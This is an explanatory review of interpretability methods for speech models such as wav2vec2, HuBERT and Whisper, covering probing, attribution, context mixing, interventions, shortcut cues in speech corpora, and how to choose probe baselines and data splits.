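# Comparing interpretability methods for speech models: when probing, attribution and related techniques mislead

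## Speech models and the methods used to interpret them

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech as input. Some transcribe speech, others recognise the speaker or the emotion in a voice, and many produce general-purpose representations that engineers later adapt to such tasks. A representation is the list of numbers (a vector of activations) that one layer of the model produces for a stretch of speech. Interpretability is the study of what these representations contain and what the model's outputs depend on.

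Knowing what a speech model represents has practical uses. An organisation that stores representations instead of recordings needs to know whether someone could still identify the speaker from them. An engineer whose system makes more errors for one gender than for another wants to know how the system handles gender. Researchers have mostly borrowed their methods from work on text and images, and Lentz, Chrupała and colleagues (2025), in the Interspeech tutorial *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, judged that work on speech had lagged behind both. The borrowed methods do not always agree, and there is usually no independent record of what a model represents to show which is right. A method can go wrong by giving different answers when repeated (low reliability) or by measuring something other than what its user thinks it measures (low validity).

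### From sound wave to representation

Much of the research concerns wav2vec 2.0, usually shortened to wav2vec2, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020). The model takes audio with 16,000 samples per second, each a single number for the height of the sound wave at that instant. The samples enter a convolutional feature extractor, a stack of seven blocks that each slide a short window along their input and output one vector per position. The windows advance in steps of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 positions, so the stack outputs one vector every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on a slice of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), called a frame, so neighbouring frames overlap by 5 milliseconds. One second of audio yields 49 vectors rather than 50 because the last window has to fit inside the recording.

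The vectors then pass through transformer layers. The "base" version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the "large" version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. Each layer updates every frame's vector with a weighted sum of information from all the frames in the recording, an operation called self-attention, and then applies a small network to each frame separately. The number of frames stays the same, and frame 30 still corresponds to about 0.6 seconds into the recording, but by layer 8 its vector may carry information from anywhere in the recording. The representation also takes up more numbers than the audio, since one second of audio is 16,000 numbers at the input and 49 × 768 = 37,632 in every layer of the base model.

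Baevski and colleagues trained the model in two stages. Pretraining is self-supervised, which means that it needs no transcripts and draws its training task from the audio itself. They hid about 49% of the frames, in spans that averaged 299 milliseconds, and trained the model to pick out the code of the true sound at each hidden frame from among 100 wrong codes, all of them from other hidden frames of the same recording. Fine-tuning continues the training on a specific task with labelled data. For speech recognition they added an output layer that gives each frame a score for every letter, and used an objective called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread a transcript's letters over the frames. Nobody therefore has to specify which frame belongs to which letter. A large model fine-tuned on ten minutes of transcribed speech,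 with a separate language model to help it choose words, reached a word error rate of 4.8% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. (Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.)

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte et al., 2021) has nearly the same architecture and the same 20-millisecond frames, but it is pretrained differently. Hsu and colleagues first sorted all frames into 100 clusters by standard acoustic measurements and trained the model to predict which cluster each hidden frame belonged to. They then repeated the procedure with 500 clusters computed from the partly trained model's representations.

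Whisper differs more in its training, input and architecture. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, without any self-supervised stage (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its input is a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and a convolution halves the rate to one frame every 20 milliseconds. Its encoder corresponds roughly to the layers described above, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece from the encoder's output and the text already written. Whisper works on fixed segments of 30 seconds, or 1,500 frames, and pads anything shorter with silence. A one-second clip becomes 50 frames of speech and 1,450 frames of padding, so an average over all the frames mostly reflects the padding.

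### Why speech is harder to interpret than text

A text model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a researcher can label each one. Speech doesn't come divided into such units. Hsu and colleagues point out that an utterance is a continuous sequence of values containing several sounds, that no list of sound units is available during pretraining, and that nobody marks where one sound ends and the next begins. Linguists describe speech using phones and phonemes. A phone is a speech sound as uttered, and a phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. The *p* in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" does not, so they are two phones of one English phoneme. Neither unit lines up with a frame. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023)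 analysed French recordings in which the average word lasted 369 milliseconds and covered 19 frames.

A researcher who wants one answer per word or utterance has to choose how to combine or select the frame vectors, and that choice can hide where information is located. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, first averaged the frames of each utterance and found that they could predict the speaker's gender about equally well from layers 10 through 21 of a wav2vec2 speech recogniser. They then tried to predict gender from each of ten evenly spaced frames separately. In the last four layers, prediction from frames in the middle of the recording fell to near chance, and the information was in the first and last frames, which often contain silence.

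Speech is also redundant. Sounds change gradually and neighbouring frames overlap, so 50 frames provide far fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence, and deleting one frame may remove little information that its neighbours lack. Each frame also mixes information about the words with information about the speaker, the speaker's mood, the microphone and the room, whereas the written word "book" is the same token whoever types it.

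Labels for frames usually come from forced alignment, which automatically matches the words or phones of a known transcript to their times in the audio. The software looks up the phones that each word should contain and finds the most probable start and end time for each. Mohebbi and colleagues used one such program, the Montreal Forced Aligner, and converted its times to frames proportionally. For example, a word that starts at 0.41 seconds in a one-second recording of 50 frames starts at frame 0.41 × 50 = 20.5, which they round up to 21. A timing error of 20 milliseconds shifts a label by one frame. That is about a twentieth of a 19-frame word but a quarter of an 80-millisecond phone, so results about phones are more sensitive to alignment errors than results about words. Speaker labels don't depend on alignment, because one label applies to the whole recording.

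### The families of methods

Researchers train a probe to test whether a property can be recovered from a layer. The probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that predicts the property from the layer's representation while the speech model stays fixed. To probe for phones, they collect frame vectors from one layer, label them by forced alignment, train the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. An encoding probe is a regression that works in the opposite direction, predicting the representation from known properties of the speech. It shows how much of the representation those properties account for. Neuroscientists have long used the same approach to predict brain activity.

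Similarity measures compare how two layers, two models, or a model and a linguistic description organise the same speech. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher takes a set of items, say 100 words, computes the distance between every pair in each space, and correlates the two lists of 4,950 distances. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combinations of dimensions in each space that correlate most strongly with each other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between items, one from each space. All three methods can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, such as a 768-dimensional layer and a 1,024-dimensional one.

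Feature attribution aims to reveal which parts of the input "contribute the most to model outputs" (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*). Gradient-based methods calculate how much an output score would change if each input value changed very slightly. Perturbation-based methods silence or replace a stretch of audio and record the change in the output. Both produce scores for the samples, frames or words of a particular recording, whereas a probe's accuracy is measured for a layer over many recordings.

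As a speech model processes its input, frames exchange information, which researchers call context mixing. Measures of context mixing estimate how much one frame or word contributes to the representation of another. The simplest is the attention weight, the share that a frame receives in the weighted sum inside a transformer layer. A large weight on a vector of tiny numbers transmits little, so Attention Norm also accounts for the size of the transmitted vector. Value Zeroing replaces what one word's frames pass on with zeros and measures how much another word's vectors change direction. Mohebbi and colleagues applied all three measures to French, where *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same and a recogniser has to infer the spelling from a preceding word such as *le* or *les*.

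In an intervention, researchers change the input or an internal activation and measure the effect on the output. They can ablate a component (remove its contribution), patch an activation (copy it from a run on one recording into a run on another) or erase a property from a representation. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) used patching and related tools to trace repetition hallucinations, in which a speech recogniser writes the same words over and over, to specific interactions between encoder and decoder. The families of methods overlap. Perturbation-based attribution is also an intervention on the input, and Value Zeroing intervenes inside the model but measures a change in a representation, which may not reach the output.

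### Decodable, large in the representation, and used

When researchers write that a model "encodes" a property, they may mean that the property can be decoded from a representation, that it accounts for much of the representation's variation, or that the model uses it to produce its output. These claims need different evidence. Speaker identity in a speech recogniser is a useful test case because a recogniser should give the same transcript regardless of who is speaking.

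It is well established that speaker identity can be decoded from speech models. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single frames of LibriSpeech, where always guessing the most frequent speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time. In the pretrained base version of wav2vec2, the probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the speakers) at the best layer. The corresponding figure for phones was 70.3%. This difference doesn't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the tasks have different numbers of labels and differ in difficulty. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, speaker accuracy fell in the later layers but remained above the guessing baseline in every layer.

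How much of the representation speaker identity accounts for is a question about variance, and Shen and colleagues used an encoding probe to measure it. They fitted a regression that predicts each frame's vector from acoustic measurements, phone probabilities, speaker labels and features of words and syntax, and computed the unexplained variance:

UV = (sum of squared prediction errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

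They then left out the speaker labels and fitted the regression again. The rise in UV is the variation that speaker identity explains and the remaining features do not. In both the pretrained model and the recogniser, leaving out the speaker labels raised UV less than leaving out the acoustic or phonetic features, and the speaker labels contributed less in the recogniser than in the pretrained model. Shen and colleagues warn that feature sets with more dimensions tend to score higher, but that is unlikely to explain this ranking, because the speaker set had roughly 250 columns, one for each speaker, and the acoustic set had only 25.

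A property can be easy to decode even if it accounts for very little of a representation's variance. Suppose that 767 of the 768 numbers in a vector each have a variance of 1 for reasons unrelated to the speaker, and that the last number is always 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another. A linear probe can tell the two speakers apart every time from the last number alone. If both speak equally often, that number's variance is 0.01, about one part in 77,000 of the total. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wav2vec2 model that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. Speaker labels accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in its top layers and phonetic features for almost none, yet a probe could still decode phones there with non-trivial accuracy.

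Neither kind of probe shows whether the recogniser uses the information. Testing that requires removing the information and checking whether the transcripts get worse. Krishnan and colleagues did this for the speaker's gender in large wav2vec2 and HuBERT recognisers. At each layer in turn, they applied LEACE, a method that changes the vectors as little as possible while making the average for female speakers match the average for male speakers. No linear classifier can then separate the two groups in that data. On LibriSpeech, the word error rate of wav2vec2 rose from 2.76% to 2.77%, which is strong evidence that its final layers do not need linearly readable gender. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, a relative increase of 40%. Krishnan and colleagues call the effects minimal overall, which describes wav2vec2 better than HuBERT. HuBERT may use gender, or the erasure may have damaged other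 information stored in the same directions.

In the early layers of both models, a non-linear probe could still detect gender after the erasure, and the next layer made gender almost fully detectable by a linear probe again. The experiment therefore leaves open whether early layers use gender.

Speaker identity would be harder to remove than gender, for which both corpora have only two labels. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five methods for finding the subspace of HuBERT's representations that holds speaker information. None isolated that information well when tested on unseen speakers. A researcher who erased such a subspace and saw no change in the transcripts could not tell whether the recogniser ignored speaker identity or still had access to it.

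A property that dominates a representation may also go unused. For example, the microphone could cause most of the variation in a layer, but if the output layer's weights are orthogonal to that variation, none of it affects the transcript. An output layer can also amplify a direction that accounts for almost no variance. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech) in models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. It reports that these models represent prosody but underuse it, and it intervenes on the internal signal to test whether prosody can be made to affect the output.

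## What can stand in for a missing right answer

An engineer can check a speech recogniser's transcript against what the speaker said, but there is no comparable record of what the recogniser relied on. Human labels can't fill this gap because they describe the audio, not how the model processed it. A classifier may agree with a listener that a clip is "angry" but have used the volume of the recording and ignored the tone of voice. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) describe two more difficulties in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. People may find it much harder to mark the exact stretch of audio that led them to a label than to give the label. Two models may also rely on different stretches of the same clip, so one marked-up clip could not be the right answer for both.

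Researchers have the model and can run it on any audio, but its weights specify arithmetic on activations, not a description in terms of words, voices or background noise. Experiments can narrow down the possible descriptions, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about language models, that experiments leave a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers therefore check an interpretation against a substitute for the right answer, and each substitute supports only some conclusions.

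### Reliability, validity and plausibility

A reliable measurement gives the same answer when repeated under similar conditions, and a valid one measures what it claims to. Shen and colleagues took both terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, for their work on the reliability of feature attribution. They write that for attribution, validity largely overlaps with faithfulness, meaning that the method highlights the parts of the input that determined the output.

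An explanation is plausible if it seems right to people, which is easy to mistake for validity. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this error in work on images. If a method highlights the object a person would have looked at, the person may conclude that the method works, although the network may be using different features.

Reliability limits how valid a method can be. Suppose that a researcher runs a method twice on the same model and clip, and that each run picks the *k* most important segments. Call the two sets A and B, and call the true set, also of size *k*, T. The correct picks in A plus the correct picks in B cannot exceed *k* + |A ∩ B|, which gives

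average share of correct picks ≤ (1 + agreement) / 2, where agreement = |A ∩ B| / *k*

If the two runs share 40% of their segments, at most 70% of the picks can be correct on average. Perfect agreement raises that maximum to 100%, but every pick could still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the first half second of a recording would produce perfect agreement on every model, including an untrained one.

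### Annotated events and acoustic measurements

For some tasks, we can reasonably assume that the model uses a particular sound, so an annotation of where that sound occurs can stand in for the right answer. Bolaños and colleagues trained a detector to decide whether a LibriSpeech recording contains the word "little". They masked parts of each recording, measured how the detector's score changed, and from this estimated the importance of every 100-millisecond segment. They located the word by forced alignment. They then scored each explanation by its AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a segment inside the word is rated more important than a segment outside it. Chance is 0.5, and all the methods they tried came close to 1.0.

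This test assumes that nothing outside the annotated region matters and that everything inside it does. Bolaños and colleagues consider the second assumption unlikely, and they checked what happens when it fails. In a kick-drum counting task, the annotated regions included the near-silent tail of each drum hit. Keeping only the first 0.25 seconds of each region brought the best method's score close to 1.0 and left the ranking of the methods unchanged. They also left out clips that the model had misclassified, because the model may have used something outside the annotation in those cases.

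*TRACE* (2026) uses a similar comparison to evaluate the model rather than the attribution method. It measures what share of the attribution falls on the sound that a question asks about, to judge whether an audio model bases its answer on that sound. This requires a valid attribution method, whereas Bolaños and colleagues had to assume that the model used the event. When attribution and annotation don't match, the comparison alone cannot show whether the model or the method is at fault.

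Researchers can use an independent acoustic measurement instead of an annotator's labels. For example, they can measure the resonant frequencies of vowels and check whether vowels with similar frequencies also lie close together in a layer. A match is evidence that the layer preserves the acoustic pattern. A mismatch could mean that the similarity measure is poor, that the acoustic measurement is inaccurate, or that the model groups vowels by something other than their sound. Neither result shows what the model's output depends on.

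### Planting a cue

Researchers can also create a right answer by changing the training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) argues, for image models, that if only certain known features carry information about the label, a model that performs well must use them, and attribution to anything else is misleading.

In an invented example, a researcher has equal numbers of two-second clips labelled "question" and "statement", and adds a 0.2-second tone at a random time to every training clip labelled "question". The trained classifier gets 99% of test clips right when the questions contain the tone. On the same clips without the tone, accuracy falls to 50% because the classifier calls every clip a statement. The clips without the tone are the original recordings, so they have no gap or click from editing that could explain the drop. The answer "question"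 therefore depends on the tone, and a valid attribution must mark the tone. If the tone fills exactly two of a clip's 20 segments, those two should rank highest. A random ranking would put both on top in one clip out of 190.

The removal step is needed because a model may ignore a planted cue. If accuracy had stayed at 99% without the tone, a method that didn't mark the tone might have been right. The answer key also covers only the clips that contain the tone. The classifier calls the other clips statements because the tone is absent, and a method can't highlight an absent tone. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case of this in images. A model learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard attribution method could not reveal the reason from the misclassified image because the image had no patch.

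Bolaños and colleagues ran a test of this kind on speech by adding a cough at a random time to every "happy" recording in a corpus of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which is good evidence that it used the coughs. Their best method located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. For a classifier trained on the original recordings, the same method highlighted the word "great" in one happy clip. That explanation is plausible, but there is no known right answer to check it against. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues planted shortcuts for a different purpose, to show how far they can distort the measured accuracy of fake-speech detectors.

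A developer with an unknown problem doesn't know what to look for, unlike someone who planted a cough in the recordings. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises this concern using tags planted in medical images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses training images that show birds only against sky and dogs only against bamboo, and also asks people to identify faulty models using attributions. Its results suggest that a method can reflect a planted background without helping people make reliable decisions.

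### Accidental shortcuts in speech data

Some speech corpora contain shortcuts that nobody meant to plant. ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used collection for training detectors of spoofed speech, which is speech that a machine has synthesised or converted to another voice. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that its genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end. They attribute this to speech synthesisers, whose developers usually trim silence from the training data. A small network that received only the duration of the leading silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts spoofed recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones. Guessing gives 50%.)

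That result shows that the cue was available, but not that other detectors used it. Müller and colleagues therefore trimmed the silence from the test recordings, and the error rate of a detector trained on the full recordings rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. When they trained RawNet2, an official baseline of the ASVspoof 2021 challenge, on trimmed recordings, its error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Trimming also removes the faint background noise in the silence. Synthesisers may imitate this noise imperfectly, which would make it a legitimate clue. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the detectors depended on the edges of the recordings, but weaker evidence that they depended on duration.

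In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added silence instead. They argue that this leaves the synthesiser's traces in the speech intact, whereas cutting out a frequency band may hide them. Adding four seconds of silence to the end of the spoofed recordings raised the detection cost (a weighted sum of the two kinds of error) from 0.004 to about 0.18 in a detector with standard training. In a detector whose training included random trimming of non-speech, the cost rose from 0.20 to about 0.28. Rubio and colleagues emphasise the relative increases, roughly 44 times and 0.4 times the original cost. The absolute increases of 0.18 and 0.08 are much closer, and the second detector had the higher cost both with and without the added silence.

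A known shortcut like this can partly test attribution methods, but it is harder to use than a planted tone. Many attribution methods replace one segment at a time with silence. Replacing an already silent segment changes very little and leaves the silence as long as before, so such a method could rate the edges of a recording as unimportant to a detector that depends on them.

### Cues spread over a recording

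Unlike a tone or a cough, which is brief, some cues are present throughout a clip. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, studied the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. A wav2vec2 model that they fine-tuned on only the silent segments detected the disease with 98.9% accuracy. After noise reduction and volume normalisation, accuracy was 63.1%. A model trained on the participants' speech could also predict their diagnoses from the interviewer's speech, with 83.1% accuracy. The recording conditions evidently differed between the groups, and background noise continues underneath the words. If an attribution method highlighted a hesitant word, that audio might have influenced the output, but a clinician would probably draw the wrong conclusion about why.

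Suppose a hum fills all 20 segments of a clip and a classifier averages the evidence from them. Each segment contributes about 5%, so small accidental differences decide which ones rank highest. If the classifier instead needs the hum in only one segment, deleting any single segment has no effect. The classifier depends entirely on the hum in both cases, but no list of top segments is correct. This may be why Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable method for speaker or gender identification, where they suspect that models use redundant clues from the whole utterance. Success with a brief sound like a cough is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for a speaker's voice or a noisy room.

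For such cues, attributing the output to acoustic properties can make more sense than attributing it to moments in time. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did this for TORGO, a corpus of 15 speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. They used Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features, and found that the most important features related to loudness. After they equalised the volume, other features became the most important, and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the original full recordings. Loudness mattered to the original classifier, but the task could be done about as well without it. The test set was a fifth of the speakers, or three people, so small differences in these scores mean little.

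Jouaiti and Ma also report that, across five clinical corpora, classifiers often did as well on silence alone as on full recordings. The evidence varies by corpus. With one set of acoustic features, classifiers scored 0.67 on silence and 0.66 on full recordings from a depression corpus, but always answering "not depressed" would also score about 0.66 there. On a Parkinson's corpus, they scored 0.52 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings.

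### Agreement and deletion

Agreement between repeated runs is evidence only of reliability. Low agreement is ambiguous if the runs use separately trained models, as in Shen and colleagues' work, because those models may have learned different cues.

Researchers have used agreement between different methods as a proxy for validity, but its value depends on whether the methods make independent errors. Suppose two methods each select one of 20 segments in a clip as the most important, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 segments, both are right in 36% of clips and both make the same wrong choice in 0.4 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every clip but are right only 60% of the time.

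Attribution methods often share a source of error, so agreement between them does not show that they are right. Bolaños and colleagues compared three ways of estimating importance, but all three used the same kind of masked clips. If masking with silence made a spoofing detector more likely to answer "genuine", it would distort all three estimates in the same direction. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some gradient-based methods gave scores that did not depend on the weights of a model's later layers. Two such methods could agree about a model even though neither depended on the layers that determined its answer. Disagreement is not conclusive either, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of a large one such as a deletion.

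Deleting the highlighted audio and measuring the change in output is a more direct test. It shows that the output depends on that audio, but only for the particular replacement used. The replacement may also create sounds that were absent from the training data, and the output may change because of them. In the kick-drum task of Bolaños and colleagues, the method that ranked best on the deletion test ranked worst when compared with annotations.

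### What human ratings measure

In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a large language model that accepts audio to explain why speech clips were fake. In one of six settings, the model received only the audio. In the other five, it also received attribution results from one or more deepfake detectors. Twenty annotators each heard five clips and read six explanations of each. They rated the 600 explanations from 1 to 5 for qualities such as correctness, specificity and support from audible evidence, and chose a favourite for each clip. The researchers had told them that every clip was fake.

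The annotators most often preferred explanations based on attributions from three detectors, choosing them for 30 of the 100 clips. Explanations based on the same kinds of evidence from a single detector came second, with 21. The three-detector explanations also scored highest for specificity, at 4.30 compared with 3.55. Li and colleagues separately compared the time ranges in the explanations with the fake parts of the audio. The three-detector setting had the lowest overlap of the six settings, at 0.134 (the shared time divided by the total time that either range covers), and 29.5% of its ranges lay entirely inside a fake part. The single-detector setting did better on both measures, with 0.242 and 49.2%. The annotators still rated the two settings almost equally for correctness, at 3.85 and 3.90.

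The ratings are evidence of which explanations people find clear, specific and convincing when they already know that a clip is fake. They don't show whether the explanations would help anyone recognise a fake, because the annotators rated no genuine clips and didn't have to decide whether a clip was fake. They also don't show what a detector relied on, because Li and colleagues instructed the language model to prioritise the audio and treat the attributions as supporting evidence, and the preferred explanations combined evidence from several detectors. The reliability of the ratings is also uncertain, because 20 annotators with 30 explanations each make 600 ratings, so only one person seems to have rated each explanation. Having several people rate the same explanations would show whether they agree, and mixing in genuine clips and explanations written for other recordings would show whether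 they can tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds convincing.

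## Training a probe and choosing its baselines

A probe's accuracy is easy to measure against labels, such as the phones from a forced alignment, but harder to explain. If a probe predicts the correct phone for 70% of frames, the speech model may have learned to separate phones during training. Alternatively, the audio may separate them so well that even an untrained network would preserve the information, or the probe itself may have learned the task from its labelled examples. Every step in setting up a probe affects how well a researcher can distinguish these explanations.

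### The label and the unit

The label a probe is trained to predict determines what its score measures. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) trained some probes to predict which phoneme a single frame belongs to and others to predict which phonemes occur anywhere in an utterance. A high score on the second task doesn't show that the model encodes when each phoneme occurs.

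Labelling errors limit a probe's accuracy. Errors in forced alignment fall mostly near the boundaries between phones, so it helps to score the frames in the middle of each phone separately. If accuracy is much higher there, misplaced boundaries may explain some of the mistakes, although neighbouring sounds also blend at the boundaries.

The unit is the stretch of speech that each vector represents. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues ran each audiobook segment or conversational turn through the model, then averaged the frame vectors within each phone or word. Cutting out the phones first would have removed the surrounding speech from the model's input.

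For whole utterances, Chrupała and colleagues averaged all the frame vectors and estimated the probability that phoneme *j* occurs as

P(*j*) = sigmoid(**w**ⱼ · **h̄** + *a*ⱼ)

where **h̄** is the average vector, **w**ⱼ and *a*ⱼ are the probe's weights for that phoneme, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A long utterance contains nearly every common phoneme, so a probe that always answers "yes" for *t* may be right 98% of the time. Such a high baseline leaves little room to see what the model contributes, and shorter utterances or rarer phonemes make a better test.

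### The probe and its capacity

A probe's capacity is the range of patterns it can learn. A linear probe that sorts 768-dimensional vectors into 37 phones has about 28,000 weights. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises that to about 806,000 and lets the probe combine features in non-linear ways. Some researchers prefer linear probes because they want to know what is easy to read from a representation, while others prefer larger probes because a model may store useful information in a non-linear form. A large enough probe with enough data could in principle recognise phones from the raw audio, so its accuracy would reveal little about the speech model.

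Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, tested whether the choice of probe changes which speech model looks best. They compared nine pretrained models, including versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2Vec. For each of seven tasks, they trained two probes on every model and correlated the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means both probes put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 for transcribing LibriSpeech, 0.75 for verifying speakers, 0.56 for transcribing spontaneous English and 0.15 for transcribing Basque.

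For emotion recognition, Zaiem and colleagues replaced a linear probe on time-averaged vectors, which had about 14,000 weights, with a network that had more than 7 million. HuBERT Base rose from fourth place to first, and wav2vec2 Large fell from third to last. They report a rank correlation of 0.34 between the two sets of results, but their published accuracies give 0.22. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because six of the nine models scored between 71.3% and 73.2% with the larger probe. In the test on spontaneous English, WavLM Large moved from fourth place to first, but it was first with both probes when they also used a separate language model to help choose the words.

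To see how much of the accuracy came from the larger probes themselves, Zaiem and colleagues also trained both sets of probes on spectrograms. Emotion accuracy on spectrograms rose from 48.5% with the linear probe to 65.7% with the larger one, while the average for the nine pretrained speech models rose from 67.7% to 73.0%. The pretrained models' advantage therefore shrank from 19 percentage points to 7. In speaker verification, two of the nine models did worse than the spectrogram once the probe was larger.

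The choice of probe also changed which layers seemed to matter. Each probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights during training. For emotion, the linear probes used only layers above the ninth, while the larger probes spread their weights over many layers and sometimes used mainly the first two. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear probes may pick up the words and the larger probes the sound of the voice. Reporting only one of these probes would mislead readers about where the model represents emotion.

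Zaiem and colleagues recommend larger probes because benchmarks are meant to predict how well a complete system will work. Interpretability researchers usually want to learn about the speech model itself, and a larger probe makes it harder to tell whether a result comes from the model or the probe. They can train a small probe and a larger one on the model's representation, then train both on spectrograms as a baseline. If only the larger probe succeeds, and it does much better on the representation than on spectrograms, the model probably makes the information available in a non-linear form.

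### Splitting the data by speaker and word

A probe needs separate training and test data, and assigning individual frames at random doesn't separate them. An 80-millisecond phone gives four frames with overlapping audio. If 80% of frames are randomly assigned to the training set, the chance that it contains at least one of the other three frames from a test frame's phone is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The probe has then trained on a near copy of almost every test frame. Each recording should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

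Recordings of the same speaker can leak information between the training and test sets, especially if the label never changes for that speaker. Suppose a researcher has 100 recordings from each of 40 speakers, half of whom speak dialect A and half dialect B, and splits the recordings at random. A probe could identify the speaker and output the dialect label associated with that voice in training. If it identifies 95% of the test voices correctly and guesses for the rest, it will get 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5% of the dialect labels right without detecting anything about dialect. On new speakers, the same probe would get 50%. This is a realistic risk because Shen and colleagues' linear probe could identify most speakers from single wav2vec2 frames. Researchers can detect the problem by also splitting the data by speaker and checking whether the probe's score drops.

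This problem affects phone labels less because every speaker uses most of the phones, but a probe can still adapt to particular voices. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained their phone probes on eight speakers from an audiobook corpus and six from a corpus of conversations, and tested them on three other speakers from each. For emotion recognition, Zaiem and colleagues held out one of ten speakers at a time. With only three test speakers, one unusual voice is a third of the sample, so scores for each speaker are more informative than an average over thousands of frames.

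Words can also leak from the training set into the test set. If a frame's vector carries enough context to identify the word "little", a probe could memorise that the word's first frames belong to *l* without learning to separate *l* from other sounds in general. To test for this, a researcher can remove every frame of certain words from the training set and measure accuracy only on those words, spoken by new speakers. If accuracy is much lower than on words that remain in the training set, this suggests that the probe memorised words.

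Training choices should also be made on separate data. Chrupała and colleagues used half of their data for training and the other half both to choose the best round of training and to report the score, which makes the scores slightly too high. The bias affects trained and untrained speech models alike, so it matters less for comparing them than for the absolute scores. Choosing the round on a third set of recordings would avoid the bias.

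### Baselines and the score

Different baselines rule out different explanations of a high score.

| Baseline | What a higher score for the speech model rules out |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most frequent label | The probe succeeded only because one label was common |
| The same probe on a spectrogram | The probe could read the property just as well from the sound |
| The same probe on a randomly initialised model | The architecture alone made the property readable |
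| The same probe on a model trained on other sounds | Training on any kind of audio would have been enough |
| The same probe on a model trained on another language | Training on any speech would have been enough |

The last two comparisons are more reliable the more closely the models match, so the models should have the same architecture and similar amounts of training data.

A randomly initialised model has the same layers as the trained one, but its weights are random numbers. Its activations still depend on the audio, so they can carry a lot of information about loudness, pitch and even phones. The right baseline depends on the question. An organisation that wants to know whether stored vectors reveal the speaker should look at the speaker probe's accuracy itself, because the vectors are no safer if a probe on an untrained model is just as accurate.

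Chrupała and colleagues scored their probes by relative error reduction, the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids:

RER = (baseline error − probe error) / baseline error

Chrupała and colleagues used a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. If that label covers 10% of frames, the baseline error is 90%, and a probe with 64% accuracy (36% error) scores (90 − 36) / 90 = 0.60. If the label covers 40% of frames, the same accuracy scores (60 − 36) / 60 = 0.40. This measure corrects for how common the most frequent label is, but not for the information a probe can get from an untrained network, so they always showed the scores of trained and untrained models together.

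### Trained and untrained speech models

Earlier studies had trained probes for phonemes but had not reported results for untrained versions of the speech models. Chrupała and colleagues reported them for three models. One was a transformer trained to transcribe LibriSpeech. The other two were recurrent networks, which process the frames in order and carry information from each time step to the next. One learned to match photographs with spoken captions, and the other learned to transcribe the same captions. The transcribing network was designed to be as similar as possible to the photograph-matching one, so it recognised speech much less accurately than the transformer, with a word error rate of 24.4% on its own validation data.

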